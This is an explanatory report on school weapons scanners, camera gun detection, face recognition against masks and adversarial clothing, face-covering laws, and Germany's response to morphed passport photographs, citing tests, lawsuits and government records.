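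Many officials also seemed to like the scanners. Cera and Koppelman interviewed several in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, written for Hunterbrook Media, whose affiliated investment fund held Evolv shares at the time. Bryan DalPorto, the security director in Niagara Falls, said the scanner was far more useful than a metal detector because it showed where on the body to search. His counterpart in Madera, California, said he had asked law enforcement professionals to walk through with "every weapon imaginable" before he trusted it. Officials in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, said their staff tested the machines regularly.

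Tests like these are a better reason to keep a scanner than any marketing material. But the article gives no detection rates from them, and an officer checking whether the alarm works may behave very differently from a pupil trying not to set it off.

Other districts valued the scanners as a deterrent. Granite School District in Utah pays $280,000 for a four-year lease and $250,000 a year for security staff to run the machines. Staff make up nearly four-fifths of the four-year cost, so a cheaper machine would save little unless it needed fewer people. Neighbouring Salt Lake City stopped funding the staff to cut costs, and now uses the scanners at only one high school.

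Some evidence suggests that the scanners deter pupils from bringing weapons to school. Cera and Koppelman report that Prince William County, Virginia, recorded 72% fewer knives and other non-firearm weapons in its first school year with Evolv. Pupils could have left their weapons at home, or learned to get them past the scanner. Alexandria, also in Virginia, reported a 71% fall in weapons-related incidents during a trial. Incidents are a better measure, because a weapon that gets past the scanner can still lead to one. But the number of incidents in a few schools can change a lot from year to year, so figures for similar schools without scanners would make the evidence more convincing.

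### Counting alerts in Dorchester County

Cera and Koppelman also published figures from Dorchester County, Maryland, obtained through a public records request. Over seven months, its schools scanned people 145,460 times. The scanners raised 33,515 alerts, or about 23% of scans. Staff confirmed 123 weapons, roughly one for every 271 false alarms.

Hunterbrook's financial interest does not seem to have distorted these numbers. IPVM, one of Evolv's harshest critics, obtained internal records showing 250 false alarms per real hit in the same district between September 2021 and June 2022.

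At these rates, a pupil who walked through the scanner once a day for a 180-day school year would set it off about 41 times. The subway scanners flagged only about 4% of harmless passengers, but this does not show that they are better, because pupils may carry more metal than passengers, and the police may have chosen a less sensitive setting, which would also find fewer weapons.

Dorchester's figures don't include the weapons the scanners missed, because nobody counted weapons that went through without an alert. A very good scanner and a very poor one could therefore produce the same records, as these invented totals show.

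| Weapons carried through (hypothetical) | Weapons found | Weapons missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 123 | 27 | 82% |
| 300 | 123 | 177 | 41% |
| 1,230 | 123 | 1,107 | 10% |

To find out which row is closest to the truth, the district would have to send testers through with weapons at unannounced times and count how many weapons they got inside, much as the US government does at airports. It would need separate results for testers who simply walked through and testers who tried to evade the scanner.

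The records also leave out weapons that the scanner flagged but staff did not find. In Pittsburgh in November 2024, Evolv's system flagged a pupil's gun, but the school failed to confiscate it. Staff who see hundreds of false alarms for each weapon have good reason to expect the next alarm to be false. When false alarms slowed entry to schools in Hemet, California, an Evolv manager advised staff that they did not need to "figure out what alarmed the system" as long as they cleared the threat. She was trying to spare pupils from going through the scanner two or three times, but advice like this makes a good first search more important.

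Dorchester, which had spent $1.4 million on the system, told The Intercept that the scanners played "an important role" in keeping its schools safe and that it planned to use more of them.

### Evolv after the order

Evolv has continued to grow, adding 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). That is more than the number that had been eligible to cancel. By August 2025 it had also resolved a Justice Department investigation and provisionally settled with its shareholders, at a direct cost of about $1 million.

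Evolv's advertising is now more careful, though the change began before the order. After the Utica stabbing, the company changed "Weapons-Free Zones" on its website to "Safe Zones" and then "Safer Zones". Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, found that "10X faster than metal detectors" had become "up to 10X faster". Evolv (2026) says in a brochure footnote that detection and false alarm rates vary with the settings, and that no security system will stop every threat.

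The brochure bases its claims on tests in controlled conditions, some run by Evolv and others commissioned from outside testers. Evolv's *Creating Safer Experiences for Millions Worldwide* still lists the stadium testers among its outside sources. A test that the company paid for can still be reliable, but a buyer would need the full results to judge it. The trouble over the stadium report began when Evolv published only part of the results.

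Evolv's Express scanner also has a designation from the Department of Homeland Security under the SAFETY Act, a 2002 law that limits the liability of companies whose anti-terrorism products fail in an attack. Evolv's bag scanner received one in June 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express* (2026). The department considers whether a product is effective before it grants a designation, but a designation does not guarantee that the scanner will find a pupil's knife. Congress wrote the law to encourage companies to sell anti-terrorism products, and it would probably not limit Evolv's liability for a stabbing like the one in Utica.

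### Cameras that look for guns

Some schools use software that looks for guns in the video from their security cameras. It can cover corridors and car parks as well as entrances, but it can't detect a hidden gun. Vendors usually have a person check the image before passing on the alert. One vendor, ZeroEyes, says its staff can do this within three to five seconds.

In January 2025 a pupil shot another pupil dead at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. The school's cameras ran Omnilert's gun detection software, which did not raise an alert. The district said the cameras did not have a good enough view of the gun, so this appears to have been another ordinary miss. The school board then considered spending $5 million on Evolv scanners for all its high schools, according to NationGraph's *Schools Spent Millions on AI Weapons Detectors* (2026). Scanners at the doors would at least look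 for hidden guns, which cameras cannot see, but the miss rates of both systems are unknown.

Omnilert's software made the opposite mistake in Baltimore County, Maryland, when it took 16-year-old Taki Allen's packet of crisps for a gun. Eight police officers arrived, several with their guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched Allen and three friends, who were waiting for a lift home after football practice. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) describes the lawsuit the four have brought against the school authorities, the police and the company.

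According to the lawsuit, somebody had cancelled the alert more than 10 minutes before the police arrived, but the officers had not seen the cancellation. The human check had therefore caught the false alarm, but the boys still ended up on their knees in handcuffs. A more accurate detector would make such incidents rarer. The school could also have prevented this one by making sure the officers on their way knew that the alert had been cancelled.

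## Face recognition in public places, and masks, clothing and face-covering laws

The evidence on covered faces is much better than the evidence on school weapons scanners, for which nobody has published results against people trying to beat them. When the pandemic led a large share of the world's population to wear masks in 2020, NIST measured how masks affected face recognition. Within four years the best software had recovered most of the accuracy it lost. There is far less evidence for the patterned clothes that designers sell as protection from cameras, and most of it concerns software that detects people rather than recognises faces. Some governments have responded to face coverings with criminal penalties. No police force appears to have limited or dropped face recognition because people evaded it.

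### What masks did to the software

NIST tested one-to-one matching, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, used 6.2 million photographs of a million people who had applied for US immigration benefits or crossed the US border. They digitally added masks to the border photographs, left the application photographs unmasked, and ran 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic.

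The testers set the threshold so that the software would wrongly accept no more than one impostor in 100,000. Without masks, the best algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of travellers. With the largest mask, which hid around 70% of the face, they failed to match about 5%. Other algorithms that had failed on fewer than 1% of uncovered faces failed on 20% to 50% of masked ones. Masks mainly caused the software to miss the wearer, and usually made it slightly less likely to mistake the wearer for somebody else.

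Four months later, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (2020) added 65 newer algorithms. Some developers had cut their error rates on masked faces by up to a factor of ten, but the median error rate had fallen by only about 25%, and some otherwise good algorithms still failed on 10% to 40% of masked faces. The best results with masks were now about as good as the best results without them had been in mid-2017, roughly three years earlier.

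Neurotechnology, a vendor that takes part in NIST's tests, has published summaries of later results. Its *FRTE Face Masks Effects* gives the figures for December 2023, and its *FRTE 1:1 Verification* gives those for March 2023.

| Results | Best failure rate, no mask | Best failure rate, masked | Stated limit on false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020, pre-pandemic algorithms | 0.3% | about 5% | 1 in 100,000 |
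| November 2020, newer algorithms | 0.3–0.5% | 2.4–5% | 1 in 100,000 |
| March 2023 | 0.15% | 0.72% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| December 2023 | 0.13% | 0.60% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The 5% figure comes from the largest mask, while the 2023 tests used five variants. But the stated limit on false matches was ten times stricter in 2023, which should have made the test harder. The improvement is too large for these differences to explain, though the best failure rate with a mask was still more than four times the best rate without one.

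Those seem to be the latest public figures for masks. By October 2026, Neurotechnology listed six kinds of comparison in NIST's main one-to-one test, none with masked faces. The list also no longer included a set of press-style photographs in which hair or hands sometimes hid part of the face. The best algorithm had failed on 2.93% of those photographs in March 2023.

The closest remaining tests use faces at very different angles and pictures from unattended kiosks, which sometimes cut off part of the face. In the October 2026 results, the best algorithm failed on 0.24% of the comparisons between different angles, and the median was 3.85%. For kiosk pictures, the figures were 3.34% and 13.17%. These tests don't measure performance on masked faces, but they suggest that a buyer's choice of vendor still matters a great deal when the camera gets a poor view. Ngan and colleagues advised operators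 to test their own algorithm on their own images, with real masks.

Retraining left some problems unsolved at first. In the November 2020 test, most algorithms made 10 to 100 times as many false matches when both photographs showed a mask. A threshold that normally lets through one impostor in 100,000 would then let through between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. An airport would have had this problem if it compared photographs of masked passengers at check-in with photographs of masked passengers at the gate. Two developers, Idemia and Pensees, had already avoided it.

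### How long an evasion lasts

Vendors had unusually strong reasons to make face recognition work on masked faces, because their customers' passengers and employees wore masks every day. They could also produce training examples by drawing masks on photographs they already had, much as NIST did for its tests. When only a few hundred people wear a pattern, vendors have neither the motive nor the examples to train against it. The pattern may therefore keep working for longer than masks did, although an ordinary software update could accidentally make it ineffective.

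The vendor's improvements also take effect only when the agency installs the new version. A police force still running 2019 software in 2021 gained nothing from the retraining. But the delay gives people limited protection, because police can keep recordings and search them later with newer software. Footage of someone who wore a mask in 2020 could be run through 2026 software.

Retraining also has a limit, because software cannot recover features the camera did not capture. The masks in NIST's tests left the eyes and forehead visible, and NIST did not test covered eyes. The travellers were also cooperating and mostly facing the camera, and the software compared each face with only one photograph. A camera system in a shopping street compares each face with a whole watchlist, and people may be looking at their phones. The 0.60% failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how often such a system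 would miss a masked person.

### Hiding a face, a body or a photograph

Many products that promise to defeat "facial recognition" target something else. If a woman on a police watchlist covers her face as she walks past a camera, the software may fail to find or match it. The recording still shows a person in a red coat, which an officer can follow from camera to camera.

A shirt patterned to evade surveillance usually targets software that detects whole people. If it works, the system might not count or track the wearer, or raise an alert when she loiters. Face recognition may still identify her, because that software can look for faces directly and hers is uncovered.

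She could also alter her pictures before she posts them, to corrupt the database of any company that copies them. Merged passport photographs also corrupt the reference picture, but in an official document. Altering her own pictures does nothing about pictures she doesn't control, and Wenger and colleagues list photographs posted by friends, sold by companies or held by governments. They report that the FBI can draw on driving licence photographs from most American states, covering nearly 200 million people. Altering her pictures also wouldn't affect a British police force's search of custody photographs.

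### The spectacle frames of 2016

Sharif and colleagues wanted their printed frames to be inconspicuous as well as effective. A guard watching the video should notice nothing, and the wearer should be able to blame any recognition failure on chance. Earlier researchers had tried make-up, hairstyles and glasses that emitted infrared light, some of which prevented software from finding a face, but they looked odd enough to attract attention.

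Besides their white-box tests, the researchers impersonated people on a commercial system without knowing how it worked, and found a way to evade the most popular face detector of the time. The work is therefore relevant outside the laboratory, but its results are hard to apply to a modern police system. The networks in the live tests were trained on about 40 pictures of each person and assigned every face to someone on a fixed list, whereas a modern search compares vectors computed from the faces. Recognisers and detectors have also had ten years to improve, and nobody seems to have shown that the original eyeglass frames still work.

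### Photographs altered before posting

The best-known photo-altering tools are Fawkes, released in 2020 by a University of Chicago team that included Wenger and Shan, and LowKey, which followed in 2021. Both are designed to alter a photo in ways that people can hardly see but that mislead a face recogniser trained on it.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues tested the two tools in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2022) and concluded that they gave users a false sense of security. Pictures altered to fool older recognition models did not fool newer ones, even though nobody had designed the newer models to resist them. A company that did not want to wait for newer models could run the public tools itself and use the results to train its software or to detect altered pictures.

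Their main argument is that someone who alters and posts a picture today can't change the copies others have already taken, so the alteration has to fool every model built later, while a face recognition company needs only one model that works. In most contests between attackers and defenders, each side can respond to the other, but here the person can't update a picture after it has been copied. New alterations could protect new photographs for a while, but a company may need only one usable picture of a face to recognize it.

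The tools might still be worth using against someone who searches a small collection with old software, but a person hiding from a violent former partner should not rely on them.

### Patterned clothes on sale in 2026

Simon Weckert, a Berlin artist, designed a shirt with blurry green and pink shapes in response to police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy underground station. The cameras are meant to detect objects and behaviour, and Weckert fears they will send police to homeless people lying on the ground. When a reporter held the shirt in front of himself, the box marked "PERSON" vanished from the screen, and it came back when he moved the shirt away (Koebler, 2026, *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*).

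The camera belonged to Weckert and ran YOLO, a free and widely used family of object detectors. The police have not named their software, and Weckert does not claim that the shirt would work on it, which is more candid than the claims made for the car wrap at Def Con. Koebler does not report the distance, the number of trials or what happens when the wearer turns round, so it is unclear how well the shirt would work on a street. Weckert expects to need a new pattern for each new version of YOLO, which he compares to fashion's summer and winter collections.

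There is very little independent testing of clothes like this. For the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a journalist tried products from several makers in front of an Imou home security camera that sends an alert when it detects a person. None of the garments from two of the makers, AntiAI Clothing and Yelo Pomelo, triggered an alert when she walked past, but a second program, which looked for the posture of a human body, still detected her. The review does not say how many times she walked past or in what light. The test is a useful warning that the same garment can beat one program and fail against another, but it did not involve a police camera or a watchlist.

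She also tried Reflectacles, glasses that block or reflect the infrared light some cameras use. The security camera still detected her, but her iPhone no longer recognised her. The iPhone result is weak evidence that the glasses would defeat a police face search, because a phone can reject an uncertain match and ask for the passcode.

Clothing designed to confuse object detectors is easily mistaken for protection against face recognition. Cap_able, an Italian label whose most expensive garment costs $770, tests its clothes against YOLO, an object detector, but often appears in articles about face recognition. Biometric Update described two videos, shared by a company in 2023, in which software found and recognised the faces of people wearing Cap_able's designs. The videos don't disprove the label's claim to confuse an object detector, but they mean that a buyer who wants to stay off a face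 watchlist may be buying the wrong product.

Other designs are meant to overwhelm the software with decoy faces. Daniel Preuß of Urban Privacy, a German label, said that recognition systems "freak out when they see multiple faces at once", according to Ynetnews' *Can fashion beat facial recognition?*. That is hard to believe, because police use these systems on crowds. Software that mistakes a printed shape for a face can check it against the watchlist, find no match, and still check the wearer's real face. Preuß also said that no garment can guarantee immunity. The makers of HyperFace, an earlier decoy print, never sold it because its value as camouflage "was temporary and has now passed", according to The New York Sun's *The Ugly Sweaters That Make You Invisible to Face Recognition Technology*.

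Unusual clothes might make a person easier to follow. Someone suggested to Ngan and colleagues that software could use a distinctive mask to help identify a person who always wore it, but they did not want to encourage this. An investigator would not need special software to look through footage for a green and pink shirt.

### Protection or protest

Security specialist Bruce Schneier worried in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that such clothes were "mostly security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. He wrote that there is no reason to trust them without serious testing, and that even a garment that passed a test might fail after the next software update. The record of masks since 2020 supports the point about updates.

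Defenders usually say the clothes are also a protest. Schneier quoted a commentator named Bell, who agreed that the products were untested but called fashion "a visible sign of resistance". Weckert told Koebler in September that he wanted to teach people about surveillance and show them that they did not have to accept it, which a shirt can do even if cameras detect its wearer.

But this doesn't address Schneier's concern about people who rely on the clothes. A dissident who leaves her face uncovered because she trusts the shirt could be arrested if it fails, while a student who wears it to make a point loses nothing. Makers could satisfy both groups by printing on the label which software they tested, when, and how often the garment failed.

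### Hong Kong's ban

A mask or scarf costs less than any of these garments and hides more of the face, and lawmakers have given it far more attention. Hong Kong banned face coverings at public gatherings in October 2019, after four months of protests. Some protesters feared automated recognition as well as the police at the scene. That August, a crowd sawed down "smart" lamp posts, which the government said had no face recognition.

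Carrie Lam, Hong Kong's chief executive, imposed the mask ban under a colonial-era emergency law, without a vote in the legislature. It covered lawful marches as well as illegal ones and carried a penalty of up to a year in prison. It also allowed police to order people in any public place to uncover their faces. The ban made exceptions for work, religion and health. Large crowds marched in masks within days.

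In November 2019 two judges of the Court of First Instance struck down most of Hong Kong's mask ban as disproportionate. The Court of Appeal restored it in April 2020 for unauthorised gatherings only, and rejected the power to unmask people in public places. In December 2020 the Court of Final Appeal, in *Kwok Wing Hang v Chief Executive in Council*, upheld the ban for lawful gatherings too. The judges reasoned that peaceful marches had repeatedly turned violent, and that masks emboldened people by making them hard to identify. By then Hong Kong required everyone to wear a mask in public because of Covid-19.

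### British powers at protests and near cameras

In England and Wales, police have had a narrower power since 2001, under section 60AA of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994. A senior officer who believes offences are likely in a particular area must first authorise the power's use there for a limited time. Officers can then tell people to remove anything they are wearing wholly or mainly to conceal their identity. Refusing can lead to a month in prison or a £1,000 fine.

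The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, proposed a stricter rule for protests. Wearing a covering that concealed one's identity in an area police had designated would be an offence, with defences for health, religion and work. Section 60AA gives protesters a chance to remove a mask first, but the bill as introduced did not, so someone who did not know about the designation could break the law by arriving with a scarf over their face.

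Neither rule makes it a crime simply to cover one's face near a live face recognition van. Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* describes a man in London whom officers surrounded and fined after he covered his face to avoid a scan, but the fine was for disturbing public order. Reason's *Privacy-Friendly Fashion for a Surveillance-State Age* overstates police powers by presenting British police as generally forcing people to show their faces to cameras. Still, the right to walk past with a covered face offers less protection if using it leads to a confrontation with several officers and then a fine.

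### American mask laws

Many American mask laws are older than face recognition. New York passed one in 1845, when disguised tenant farmers were attacking officials, and several southern states passed theirs in the mid-twentieth century to unmask the Ku Klux Klan. New York repealed its law in 2020 because of the pandemic. Nassau County, next to New York City, adopted a new ban in 2024, with exceptions for health and religion and a penalty of up to a year in jail. That year, North Carolina increased the penalties for people who commit crimes while masked.

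Courts have disagreed about whether anti-mask laws can be enforced against protesters. In *Church of the American Knights of the Ku Klux Klan v. Kerik* (2004), a federal appeals court let New York enforce its old anti-mask law against a Klan rally, partly because it found that the mask added nothing to the message of the robe and hood. In *Ghafari v. Municipal Court* (1978), a California court struck down that state's law in a case about Iranian students who had covered their faces at a demonstration because they feared that the Shah's government would punish them or their relatives.

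### The case for and against making people uncover

Supporters of mask bans argue that people behave worse when nobody can identify them, and that when a masked protester smashes a shop window, the shopkeeper has little hope of compensation. This is a good argument for punishing people who wear masks to commit crimes, but a weaker one for banning masks at a peaceful march, because most of the people the ban affects have done nothing wrong.

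Opponents point to illness, religion and fear of reprisals. Face recognition strengthens the argument about reprisals. In 1978 an informer had to know the Iranian students by sight or show their photographs to someone who did. Today a foreign government could search one clear photograph of a crowd against pictures from social media. A law that makes protesters uncover their faces now also exposes them to this kind of search, which lawmakers may not have considered when they wrote it.

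If better software can often recognise a person from the eyes and forehead, medical masks hinder police less, so the case for banning them at protests is weaker. But protesters who rely on these masks are also less protected from identification than they think, and may respond by covering more of their faces. None of the three jurisdictions seems to have measured whether its rules reduced violence or helped police to identify offenders.

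### Why police forces have limited face recognition

Concerns about bias and privacy have changed police practice several times. San Francisco barred its police from using face recognition in 2019, during a debate about civil liberties. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully. The force had left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and had not done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias. Detroit's police agreed in 2024 not to arrest people based on a face search alone, to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom they had wrongly arrested. British police chiefs raised their match threshold that year because of bias, though only for a month, and the Home Office later bought a new algorithm.

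No comparable case involving evasion seems to exist. Masks came closest, because they made much face recognition software less accurate almost immediately, but vendors retrained it. When protesters covered their faces, governments changed the law to restrict face coverings.

One likely reason is that evasion leaves little evidence. If a wanted man walks past in a scarf, the system records no alert and nobody learns that it missed him, whereas a man arrested because of a false match knows about it and can sue. A police force might also see evasion as a reason to buy better software or more cameras, while a court ruling on privacy can make it stop using face recognition. British police have continued to expand live face recognition while the patterned clothes have been on sale, and Ynetnews reports plans for permanent cameras on Oxford Street.

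## Merged passport photographs and the change in how photos are taken

A passport photograph that blends two people's faces can match both of them, so two people can share one genuine passport. German officials did not know how often anyone had submitted such a picture, but they decided that they could not reliably detect them, so they changed how photographs reach the passport office. Since May 2025, applicants have had to get their picture taken at the office or by a photographer who sends it through a secure channel. Vendors responded to masks with better software and governments responded with penalties, whereas this change removed most of the opportunity to submit a merged photograph.

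### How one photograph matches two people

The software at an automated border gate has to allow for ageing and new haircuts, so it accepts a traveller whose feature vector is close enough to that of the passport photograph. A merged photograph, or "morph", exploits that tolerance. Suppose that, on an invented scale, the gate accepts distances of up to 0.6, and two people's vectors are 1.0 apart, so neither could use the other's passport. A photograph whose vector lies halfway between theirs is 0.5 from each, so the gate would let both through.

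According to NIST's guidance for agencies, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), a merged photograph can also fool a border officer. An alert officer would probably notice a blend of a man and a woman, but a blend of two people of the same sex and similar age and race is much harder to spot.

The attack succeeds at the passport office, before anyone reaches the border. One of the two people applies for a passport in their own name and submits the merged picture. The clerk sees a reasonable likeness, and the office issues a genuine passport with all its security features. A sharper camera at the border would not help, because the gate would still compare faces with the merged picture.

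Better face recognition has not helped much against merged passport photographs. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* describes a talk that NIST's Mei Ngan gave in May 2026. Over seven years, five leading vendors had greatly reduced how often their software failed to recognise people, but it was still about as likely as before to accept merged photographs. Ngan hoped that software able to tell twins apart might eventually solve the problem.

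### From an art project to the passport office

Artists used merged photographs before academics wrote about them. In 2010, twelve members of the Czech group Ztohoven merged their ID photos and lived as one another, according to Vice's *German Art Activists Get Passport Using Digitally Altered Photo of Two Women*. The state took eight years to cancel a marriage that took place during the project.

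An industry white paper, *Facial morphing* (2019), dates the first known criminal case to 2013, when German federal police found a merged picture in a British passport. Someone had stuck it over the original photograph, so a careful examiner could have found signs of tampering, but there are no such signs when the passport office itself prints the merged picture.

*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) gave the first academic description of the attack, through the story of a wanted man who asks a friend to help him fly abroad. By December 2015, the biometrics researcher Christoph Busch was pressing European officials to act. He later summed up his message as "Brussels - we have a problem!" in *Morph Passports and Border Control* (Busch, 2020).

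In 2018 a member of the German art collective Peng! applied for a passport at a Berlin office with a photo that was half her own face and half that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. She got the passport, which showed that an office would accept a merged photo but did not test a border check, since Mogherini presumably never tried to travel on it. The interior ministry told Vice that the case was a one-off, not a "systematic manipulation of photos".

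The ministry was already working on a bill when Der Spiegel reported the stunt. Government correspondence published by FragDenStaat, a freedom-of-information site, shows that the ministry first consulted other ministries about the bill on 29 August 2018, more than three weeks earlier. Peng! therefore probably did more to publicise the problem than to start the reform, although the early draft may not have covered photographs.

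### How many people have done it

Slovenian police had found more than 40 cases of merged passport photographs by 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Morphing attack detection for face biometric spoofs needs more generalization datasets*. A professional service had supplied Albanians with Slovenian passports to travel to Canada. In Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport*, Busch said that buyers could get the passport with an itinerary through Vienna and Warsaw. The article puts the number of cases found at European borders at more than 1,000.

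*Improving Detection of Manipulated Passport Photos* (Schwarz, Schwarz and Creutzburg, 2021) reports at least 1,000 cases of merged passport photographs in Germany alone over five years, based on a survey of experts at a conference for security printers. These experts may have known of cases that never became public, but more than one may have counted the same case, and some may have had something to sell.

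Agencies reported far fewer cases when iMARS, an EU research project, surveyed 20 of them in 19 countries. About half had never found a merged photograph, and the others had found between one and five each, according to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*. The total was therefore at most about 50. Slovenia alone had nearly that many cases, so the survey probably missed some of the agencies that had found the most.

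The German government said it had no figures on merged photographs in *Auswirkungen der verpflichtenden Nutzung von elektronischen Lichtbildern im Passwesen und dem PointID-System* (2026), its answer to questions from Green members of parliament. Police record suspected cases together with all other document forgery, a category that came to 87,969 offences in 2025. Even the right category can be unclear, as the state government of Saxony-Anhalt listed three offences that a merged photograph might involve, depending on the circumstances.

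All these figures leave out people who shared a passport without being caught.

### What detection software can do

Since June 2018, NIST has run an open test of software that detects merged photographs. Developers submit programs, and NIST runs them on ordinary and merged photographs that the developers have never seen. The merged ones range from crude blends with obvious flaws to blends with almost no visible trace. NIST measures how many merged photographs each program misses when it wrongly flags a fixed share of ordinary ones.

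Some programs examine only the suspect photo, which is all a passport office has when someone applies for the first time. They look for traces of blending, which vary by method. Others can compare the face with one in a second photo known to be genuine, such as one taken at a border gate, so it matters less whether the blending method is known.

| Results | Merged photographs caught, one picture only | Caught with a second, genuine picture |
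|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Generally under 12% | Very few |
| August 2025, best cases | Up to 100% for familiar methods, well below 40% for unfamiliar ones | 72–90% |
| May 2026 | No overall figure, unfamiliar methods still difficult | About 72% for one leading program |

The 2020 figures come from *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020), and the 2025 figures come from a NIST release. Both sets apply when the software wrongly flags 1% of ordinary photographs, although the release states that rate only for single pictures. The 72% in the last row does not mean that detectors got worse, because Ngan and colleagues were describing one program and NIST had recently added two new types of merged photograph.

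Detectors' weakness on unfamiliar merging methods was already visible in 2020. The University of Bologna's program missed only 5% of photographs merged with Bologna's own technique, while the general miss rate was above 88%. A vendor who tests a detector on the pictures it learned from could therefore report an excellent result that is little evidence of how well the detector would do on photographs merged with other software.

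The detectors did worse when NIST printed photographs and scanned them back in, and most of the 2020 programs labelled nearly everything as merged, including genuine pictures. *Printed and Scanned* (October 2026) still describes single-picture detectors as fragile under these conditions. Passport offices that accept applications by post most need a detector, but they often scan printed photographs, which are the least suitable for one.

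Staff would also have to investigate many false alarms. The German government expected offices to issue about 57 million documents over five years, or 11.4 million a year. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of applications would raise about 114,000 false alarms a year. If those applications included 200 merged photographs, in line with the estimate by Schwarz and colleagues, and the detector caught 72% of them, staff would investigate nearly 800 genuine applicants for each merged photograph they found. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, the test's public results page, now uses a stricter limit of 0.3%, which would still mean about 34,000 false alarms a year.

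Ngan and Grother advise agencies to set the threshold according to their risk and how many flagged cases their staff can handle. At a busy border gate, the operator might skip the check for passports from countries that take photographs under supervision. Ngan has since suggested running detectors in the background and investigating flagged cases afterwards, which would not delay travellers and would help show how common the fraud is.

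When software flags an application, the guidance recommends checking the picture for visible flaws and comparing it with the applicant's earlier photographs. If doubts remain, the office can call the applicant in and take a new picture. An office that can do this for doubtful cases can also do it for everyone, and the guidance calls keeping merged photographs out of applications one of the most effective defences.

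### How Germany changed the rule

The German interior ministry sent a draft law to trade associations in December 2019. Bundesregierung (2020), an answer to parliament about lobbying, refers to the "nationalisation" of passport pictures, which suggests that the ministry planned to have all passport photographs taken in government offices. Photographers stood to lose a steady source of income. On 2 February 2020 a delegation of them met the interior minister, Horst Seehofer, after a member of parliament arranged the meeting.

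The cabinet adopted a softer version that June. In its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Sicherheit im Pass-, Ausweis- und ausländerrechtlichen Dokumentenwesen* (Bundesregierung, 2020), the government explained that taking every picture in an office would have been the most secure option, but that it rejected this because of the economic effect on the photo trade. Many groups had commented on the draft, and nothing in the record shows that the meeting with Seehofer was decisive.

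The bill argued that merged photographs threatened the basic purpose of a passport, and that no technology could reliably find them, especially after printing and scanning. Another reason it gave was that in some municipalities, up to 60% of the photographs submitted did not meet the biometric rules, and offices had accepted them anyway.

The Bundestag passed the law on 5 November 2020, and the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, approved it three weeks later. The photograph rule took effect on 1 May 2025, though offices could accept printed pictures for another three months. Applicants can now use a terminal at the office for €6 or go to a registered photographer, who uploads the picture to a certified cloud service and gives them a printed code. The office scans the code to download the picture, according to the interior ministry's leaflet for photographers (Bundesministerium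 des Innern, 2025), so the applicant never handles the file.

By June 2026, about 4,950 of roughly 6,500 offices had terminals from Bundesdruckerei, the federal printing company. These terminals took about a third of the photographs. Photographers sent another 40% through the cloud, and the rest presumably came from other manufacturers' equipment.

### Who pays

In 2020 the government estimated that equipping nearly all offices with terminals would cost €171 million over five years. The photo trade expected to spend up to €13.5 million on the change, and up to €2.75 million a year afterwards if it used a cloud service. If there really were 1,000 merged photographs in five years, the terminals would cost about €171,000 for each one they prevented. That figure overstates the cost of the security benefit, because the terminals should also result in fewer unusable pictures.

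Photographers say they cannot compete with a €6 photograph when studios usually charge €10 to €30, and their association has called the rule a massive intervention in the market. Some suspect the government is subsidising the terminals through the price of identity cards, which rose from €37 to €46 in February 2026.

The government's statements give them some grounds for suspicion. Under the 2020 bill, the €6 fee was to pay for the equipment. In 2026 the government said the fee covered the offices' expenses and did not relate to Bundesdruckerei's costs. When asked directly whether card prices helped pay for the terminals, it did not deny it, but replied that applicants who used a photographer still needed the office's equipment for their fingerprints.

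Applicants who used to take their own pictures now pay at least €6. At first, some municipalities sent families with small children to a photo studio, saying their terminals did not work for children under 1.20 metres tall. The government says the manufacturer has since improved the terminals and smaller children can use them with help.

### Countries that still accept applicants' own pictures

Many countries still let applicants supply their own photographs. Britain has long accepted digital pictures that a friend took on a phone, and the United States has long accepted prints by post. This is cheaper and more convenient, particularly for people who live far from an office, but both methods give applicants a chance to alter the picture. Sending a digital file, as in Britain, only avoids the loss of image quality from printing and scanning.

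As a compromise, Ireland's passport service worked with a photo company on coded pictures so that applicants can apply from home with a photograph from a known provider, as Biometric Update's *Germany bans passport photo morphing to prevent biometric spoofs at border checks* describes. Such a code can show where a picture came from, but the passport service still has to trust the provider.

Differences between countries matter because passports are used outside the country that issued them. Germany's rule protects a Canadian border officer who inspects a German passport, but it doesn't protect German officers from merged photos in passports issued by countries that accept pictures by post.

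### Why Germany could change the procedure

A passport office has much more control over its reference photographs than a police force has over faces in the street. It can refuse to issue a document until the applicant complies, and nearly everyone has a reason to. Germans already had to visit the office, and since August 2021 they have had to give fingerprints for identity cards as well as passports, so adding a photograph to that visit was a fairly small change. In a country where people renew passports by post, the same rule would require millions of extra journeys.

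The government could also recover at least some of the cost through fees. Even so, nearly seven years passed between the first consultation among ministries and the start of the rule.

### What the rule leaves open

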